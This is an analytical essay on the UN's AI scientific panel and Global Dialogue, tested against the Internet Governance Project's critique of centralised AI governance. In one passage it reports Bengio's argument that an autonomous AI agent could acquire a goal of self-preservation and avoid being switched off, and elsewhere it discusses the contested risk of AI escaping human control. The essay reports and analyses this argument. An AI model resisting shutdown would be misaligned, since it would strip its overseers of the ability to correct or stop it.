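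Brookings' *Network Architecture for Global AI Policy* takes the opposite position on continuity, describing today's most advanced models as unlike earlier technologies in breadth, complexity and versatility. People are still discovering uses for them, and their scale makes it difficult to understand everything they can do. A spam filter's developer knows what it is for, but the developer of a large general model may not know what it can do until after training, which makes testing and disclosure more of a problem than they were for spam filters.

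Old problems can also justify new institutions. Trademark law existed long before domain names, yet the trademark disputes of the 1990s helped lead to ICANN because the domain name system gave them a new global form. Mueller has spent much of his career defending ICANN. He can argue that the UN is the wrong body to govern AI, but AI may still need its own institution even if the underlying problems are old.

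A more basic difficulty with Mueller's claim that *every* problem came earlier is that the internet never created a serious prospect of software escaping human control. He can leave this danger off the list only if he is right that it is imaginary.

### AGI and the risk of extinction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can match humans across most intellectual tasks. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) introduced a paper in which Mueller rejects as a fallacy the idea that a machine could have a general intelligence like a human's. He also accuses those who fear AGI of attributing human qualities to machines. A later version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025. In a Georgia Tech press release about it, Mueller said that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political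 implications of technology".

At the October 2024 workshop, Mueller argued that AGI as an autonomous entity is a myth. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, accepted this and described how companies use the term for their own purposes. The journalist Nirit Weiss-Blatt showed that a few large donors from the effective altruism movement had funded much of the promotion of extinction fears. The organisers add in their summary that the prospect of an all-powerful AGI is being used to justify "the centralization of power over the digital ecosystem". Participants agreed that the threat of extinction should no longer motivate public policy.

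Agreement among 30 people at an IGP event is weak evidence of opinion in the field, and a claim can be true regardless of who funds its promotion. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, write that the plausibility of AI escaping human control "remains highly contested".

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio offers an answer to the charge of anthropomorphism in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, which describes two ways an AI could acquire a goal of self-preservation. A person could specify the goal. It could also arise unintentionally, for mathematical reasons, because an autonomous agent that seeks the best chance of achieving some other goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. This argument doesn't require the machine to have feelings or a human desire to live, but it does require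 an agent that can plan and act well over long periods, so whether it applies to a given AI depends partly on that AI's capabilities.

AI capabilities have changed a great deal since 2024. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR found that this time horizon had reached about an hour, after doubling about every seven months since 2019. In April 2026, as the Internet Governance Project reported, Anthropic described a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to.

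Both examples are largely about software, so they show more about autonomy than about breadth. Writers still disagree about the words used to describe breadth. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises a *Nature* commentary that declared AGI had already arrived. The commentators judged language models by their performance across many domains, and Salvaggio objects to the theory of mind behind that test. Regulators do not need to settle this dispute, because a model that can do a wide range of long tasks raises the same practical questions whether or not it thinks.

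IGP's sceptical forecasts have a mixed record. In October 2025 it wrote that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeing diminishing returns from newer, more powerful models. As a claim about capability, that is undercut by the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview six months later. IGP also predicted a slow financial bust over four or five years, citing a projection that OpenAI's losses could reach $44 billion between 2023 and 2028. It is too early to judge that prediction.

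IGP also doubts that recursive self-improvement will produce an all-powerful system. It pointed out that Anthropic itself calls such self-improvement "not inevitable", though Anthropic added that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

Another of IGP's arguments is much weaker. In its June 2026 post, IGP observed that three years had passed since a well-known open letter called for a pause, "yet humans are still around". The letter's supporters feared systems that did not yet exist, so survival until 2026 is no evidence against that fear. The recent results do undermine the confidence of the 2024 workshop. They do not show that a machine will seek power, but they make it harder to dismiss autonomous AI as a myth.

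### Rules for applications

IGP describes its alternative most fully in its comments to India. A medical diagnosis program might go through the same kind of review as a prescription drug or other medical technology, with similar liability. Software that navigates aircraft should meet the same standards as other aviation technology. In many other cases, the buyers and sellers of AI products would settle liability by contract, as companies already do when they license training data. IGP accepts that high-risk applications may need more state intervention.

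One advantage of regulating uses of AI is that a medical regulator, for example, already knows what a wrong diagnosis can do to a patient. Another is that the rules can be enforced without power over computing in general. Strait supported the focus on use at the workshop by arguing that safety is not a property of a model itself, because its benefits and dangers depend on what people do with it and whom it affects. Dean Ball, another speaker, called rules for models "wildly premature" in 2024, though he did not reject them in principle.

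A general model with a dangerous skill is harder to fit into this scheme. The Internet Governance Project noted that Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make the model generally available. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software.

No sector regulator is responsible for a model like this, because hacking is only one of its many uses and the victims could be in any industry. Criminal law can punish a hacker after an attack, but the protection in April came from a restriction on the model itself, which Anthropic imposed voluntarily.

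IGP could reply that help with hacking is also an application, and that the law should hold providers liable for offering it. That could work when the provider runs the model on its own servers and can refuse requests. But if anyone can download the model and run it privately, liability would not work because no provider is there to refuse requests, so any check has to come before the model's release.

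The Internet Governance Project (IGP) told the Indian government that regulation should depend on how much harm a product could do, whether or not anyone calls it AI. A general model is also a product, and IGP conceded in June 2026 that Claude's ability to find software flaws poses "real cybersecurity risks". IGP's standard would therefore allow a government to review the few most capable models before release and leave the rest of computing alone, by the same reasoning that supports reviewing diagnostic software the way drugs are. IGP's best objection is about who would do the reviewing, since in the United States security agencies have been given the job.

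## The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue tested against the critique

### IGP's view of the two bodies

IGP called for an end to WSIS in June 2025, commented on the WSIS+20 review that July and December, and rejected a global pause on AI in June 2026. None of these pieces named the scientific panel or the Global Dialogue, although the Compact had promised both in September 2024. IGP also organised an official preparatory event for India's AI Impact Summit in January 2026, and put Mueller on a panel about the foundations of AI governance. The Internet Governance Project's *Join the Conversation* (2025) gives the event's programme, which lists sessions on export controls, copyright and developing countries' access to AI, but none on the UN's new bodies.

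Any account of what IGP thinks of the panel and the Dialogue is therefore an inference from its general arguments, which support two different conclusions. In CircleID's *Should WSIS End?*, Mueller wrote that centring the internet governance debate on multilateral processes biases it against the multistakeholder model, and may even suggest to the public that non-governmental institutions need the approval of states. The same reasoning would count against the Dialogue, because a UN meeting that became the main place to discuss AI would make governments look like the natural authority over it. But Mueller also wrote that powerful governments do not try to resolve their digital conflicts in processes run by the UN's Economic and Social Council. If the same is true of bodies under the General Assembly, the Dialogue is more likely to be irrelevant than dangerous.

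IGP came closer to a usable standard in *WSIS+20 the UN swallows the IGF* (2025), its comment on the WSIS+20 outcome. Some states, mainly developing countries and China, had wanted a new forum for governments alone, and the compromise gave governments their own track inside the IGF. IGP thought this was "not a bad idea", provided governments discuss the positions they form there with the other stakeholder groups. By this standard, the Dialogue may hold sessions for governments, but governments should not agree among themselves and simply announce the result to everyone else.

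### The panel and the IPCC

The advisory body used the IPCC as its model for the panel, but the two differ in who controls the text. The IPCC's members are governments, which elect its leadership and approve the summary of each major report line by line, after hundreds of scientists have spent several years on the full assessment. The AI panel has 40 members, who report every year, and resolution 79/325 gives governments no power to approve their wording. Governments get briefings instead, such as the one on 19 June recorded in the UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Governments therefore have less control over the AI panel's findings than over the IPCC's, and a much smaller group of experts has more control than the IPCC's scientists do.

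Governments approved the panel's members in February 2026, when the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the Secretary-General's 40 candidates, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the ITU, the members come from universities, industry, civil society and the technical community. None of these communities chose them, so IGP could repeat its complaint about the IGF's Leadership Panel, that the appointees are unaccountable. The complaint would have less force here, because a scientific panel is supposed to assess evidence and does not claim to represent anyone.

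The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel met in New York on 3 March, although *Developments in the internet governance environment in April 2026* (2026), from DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, counts a late April meeting in Madrid as the first formal one. The panel's first report was ready by early July, about four months after the New York meeting. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) describes a 50-page document on seven areas: research on AI itself; its management and governance; and its effects on the economy, on public services and sciences from medicine to farming, on security and the environment, on democracy and human rights, and on cultural life, individual liberty and child safety.

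That leaves about seven pages for each area, which is enough for an overview but not for the kind of assessment that made the IPCC authoritative. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the panel warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's growth and capabilities. It also said that policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but that the evidence lags behind the technology and may arrive too late. Guterres named the speed of development, the concentration of power over AI and the persuasiveness of AI-generated falsehoods as the main points.

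Mueller would probably accept the description of the dilemma but distrust its use. If evidence always comes too late, a government can justify almost any early restriction, and IGP has spent years opposing restrictions justified by uncertain threats. Two of Guterres's three points, concentrated platforms and online falsehoods, were also disputes about the internet long before chatbots. This supports Mueller's claim of continuity more than it supports the case for a separate AI panel.

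None of this gives the panel a monopoly. It does no research of its own and cannot stop anyone else from publishing an assessment. Bengio also chairs a competing one, the International AI Safety Report, which a group of governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. He therefore leads the two best-known international reviews of the field, and Mueller rejects his view that AI could escape human control. Because the two reviews share a leader, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people led them.

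The panel will matter most to governments that have no AI institute of their own. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, start from the premise that countries need a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. They draw on international bodies for nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change to propose a design that balances scientific rigour with political legitimacy. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, likewise thinks the panel can give governments common evidence only if it is independent, expert and legitimate.

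These aims sometimes conflict. Governments are more likely to trust a panel they have helped to select, but the more they shape it, the less independent it is. A mistake by the panel could also spread to every country that relies on its evidence. This is a form of centralisation, though a mild one as long as other reviews exist and nobody has to follow the panel's.

At their annual meeting in Brussels on 26 May 2026, European participants in internet governance proposed non-voting liaisons between the panel and the IGF's advisory group, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026). The liaisons would improve the flow of information but give the IGF no part in the panel's conclusions, so they would not satisfy Mueller's demand that participants share in decisions.

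### The meeting in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the ITU's AI for Good summit. *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people took part. The organisers grouped the discussions under four headings: the opportunities AI offers, unequal access to it, safety and trust, and human rights. A speaker in the UN Transcripts' *Setting the Scene* says the organisers had received some 1,600 written contributions.

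Governments had more time on the main stage than other stakeholders. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the scientific panel an hour on the first morning to present its report, followed by two hours for governments and one for all other stakeholders. In the afternoon, the sessions on opportunities and unequal access ran at the same time, so large delegations could cover both but people who came alone could not. In the last plenary, according to the UN Transcripts' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, governments and other stakeholders held a moderated exchange.

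The Geneva meeting made no decisions, and its only formal product is the co-chairs' summary. It took no power away from companies, standards bodies or national regulators, so the claim that the Dialogue centralises decisions does not hold for 2026. IGP also has little to object to under its standard for government sessions, since governments spoke separately for two hours but did not use the time to settle a common position.

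Mueller's test is more damaging, and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuses, applied a very similar one after the meeting. It complained in Tech Policy Press' *The internet had a north star* that the Dialogue treated stakeholders as "mere guests rather than co-governors", and that the format allows participation but "stops short of sharing power". WITNESS added that some major developers of the most advanced models were absent. It wants stronger rules on AI than Mueller does, so the complaint they share about participation does not depend on a preference for markets.

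One reply to IGP is that if governments decided nothing in Geneva, companies and campaigners lost nothing by having no vote. The reply will be weaker in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must look for common understandings among governments. Other stakeholders' contributions will inform that exercise, but they will not be parties to the result, so by IGP's standard this is the provision that most deserves attention.

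The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* credits the organisers with being more candid than usual, because they acknowledged from the start that the Dialogue might duplicate other meetings or be inclusive only in name. The Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, investors, academics and human rights groups, found it unclear how far the organisers would use the suggestions they had collected. Duplication was already a concern in the WSIS follow-up, where the plans DENIC described in April called for close cooperation between the IGF and the Dialogue.

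### One technology or many uses

Mueller also objects that AI is too varied to govern as one thing. The panel's seven areas only partly support this. Health, education and agriculture are fields in which people use AI, and child protection and democracy are interests that some uses threaten. Only the chapter on AI research is mainly about the technology itself. A regulator for medicines or schools could use the relevant chapter and ignore the rest, much as Mueller recommends.

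The panel and the Dialogue are less selective than the chapters. A single panel covers everything from crop research to elections, and the Dialogue's heading of safe and trustworthy AI covers both a hospital's diagnostic software and a general chatbot. The Assembly did exclude military AI, but that exclusion depends on how the AI is used, since an army and a hospital can run the same model. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the line between civilian and military uses is blurring.

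A sharper version of the objection follows from Mueller's account of the digital ecosystem, although he has not applied it to these bodies. If AI cannot be separated from chips, data and networks, the UN should have added AI to a forum that already covers the rest instead of giving it a separate panel and annual meeting. IGP's proposal to widen the IGF from internet governance to digital governance would have allowed that. The practical drawback of the UN's choice is that experts on data or semiconductors now have another process to follow.

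### The objections from Washington and CEPA

The US government opposes both bodies for reasons that only partly match IGP's. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members five months later, the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

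Washington fears that the panel and the Dialogue may come to exercise "centralised control", which neither does now. The administration prefers bilateral partnerships, which often include AI developers, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). These partnerships extend to investment in data centres in countries such as Norway and the United Arab Emirates. G7 members have also discussed a scheme to give only certain "trusted partners" access to advanced models, which Chatham House expects to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

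That alternative is not governance by non-state actors in Mueller's sense. Companies take part, but a government chooses the partners and the terms, and engineers, academics and civil society have no recognised role. IGP also objects to American security agencies reviewing models before release. IGP and Washington therefore share the same doubts about the UN but disagree about what should replace it.

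Fiona Alexander's view is closer to IGP's. She was a senior official at NTIA during the transfer of its role over the domain name system. In *UN attempts AI power grab*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, she says the AI proposals smell of "a backroom UN power grab" because they appeared in the draft Compact while the advisory body was still debating its own report. She connects them to an ITU meeting in Dubai a decade earlier, where Russia, China and several Arab governments sought a larger UN role in the internet and Western countries resisted.

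Alexander is right about the sequence, but later events do not fit the accusation well. When governments negotiated the terms of the two bodies in 2025, they cut back the advisory body's design and provided no budget. If UN officials were trying to seize power, member states left them with little of it.

### Countries without another seat, and companies with too much power

The best argument for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue is that 118 countries would otherwise have no forum on AI. The advisory body found these countries in none of the seven main initiatives outside the UN, and multistakeholder institutions such as ICANN do not cover AI. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University paper, that the UN must lead on AI and that the Dialogue should be "action-orientated".

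Mueller's test also poses a problem for this argument. If participation without a share in the decision is meaningless for an engineer, it is hardly worth more to a small state, since companies and a few governments make the important decisions about AI. The Dialogue does give a small state some things, such as a summary of the evidence, contacts and a public place to object. In 2027 the state will also have a say in the common understandings, which a civil society group will not. The UN is correcting an inequality between states by giving governments a status that others lack. People who trust their government to represent them will see this as a gain, but IGP is unlikely to, because it has seen governments use such status to defend censorship.

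Other critics think the bodies do far too little. The Tech Policy Press article *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it* credits the panel with confronting corporate power more directly than earlier UN documents on AI. But it accuses the panel of treating countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem, when wider adoption would bring more users and investment to the same dominant companies. The panel named the concentration of computing power, data and talent but did not recommend reforms to redistribute control over them.

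Part of that criticism should be directed at the General Assembly, which told the panel to be "non-prescriptive". A recommendation to break up or tax the large developers would have exceeded that mandate, but the panel could still have assessed the evidence on such measures without endorsing any. These critics regret that the UN cannot redistribute control of computing resources, whereas IGP's Mueller would regard an institution that could do so as a threat. Both can agree that the present bodies do not change who controls those resources.

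### Guterres's call for a global framework

Guterres asked for much more at the end of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. He urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Assembly had left incident sharing out of the Dialogue's themes a year earlier. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

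The next day he linked the plan to the two bodies. He told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives all countries the same evidence, and that governments "must use them to build effective cooperation". In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he described common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks. He also said the companies building these systems must be accountable, as manufacturers are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

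This strengthens the charge of centralisation in one respect. The advisory body had presented the panel and the Dialogue as a light structure for connecting existing efforts, but Guterres now treats them as steps towards common rules with oversight. Critics who predicted that forums for discussion would become a base for something larger can cite his words. The framework would also be multilateral, with governments agreeing the rules and companies answering for their conduct.

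The call does not itself transfer any power, however, and Guterres did not specify the most important detail, who would carry out the oversight. A new UN agency with access to models would concentrate authority far more than a network of national institutes or accredited private testers following a common method. His comparisons do not answer this question because they include different arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites itself, while national authorities certify aircraft and approve medicines under partly shared standards.

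Mueller could also challenge the comparisons. Aircraft and medicines are products with known uses, and he already favours regulating AI in those fields. It is less clear what they have in common with a general-purpose model. But Guterres asked for baselines for frontier systems, meaning the most advanced ones, and not for all software that learns from data, so much of the objection that AI has no boundaries does not apply to his request.

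Support for a framework of this kind extends beyond the UN Secretariat. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants in Bridgetown had urged an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips, which would spread computing power more widely. Mottley wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, which is hard to reconcile with control from UN headquarters.

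Rivalry between the major powers is a larger obstacle than the design. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI* describes Washington, Brussels and Beijing as pursuing openly competing visions, and quotes Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, on how much harder consensus has become. In June 2026, the Internet Governance Project (IGP) made a similar argument about a pause, writing that if a new institution requires states to share data and perhaps lose a competitive advantage, "it is unlikely to happen". The panel and the Dialogue could be created because they required neither. Independent testing of the most advanced models would require states to share data and might make them lose a competitive advantage, so by IGP's reasoning Guterres's framework will fail rather than take over.

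Guterres will not be in office to pursue it, since his term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor will have until November 2027 and could make progress before then at the second Dialogue, in New York, and at the General Assembly's review of the Compact. The review can also change or end the terms of both AI bodies.
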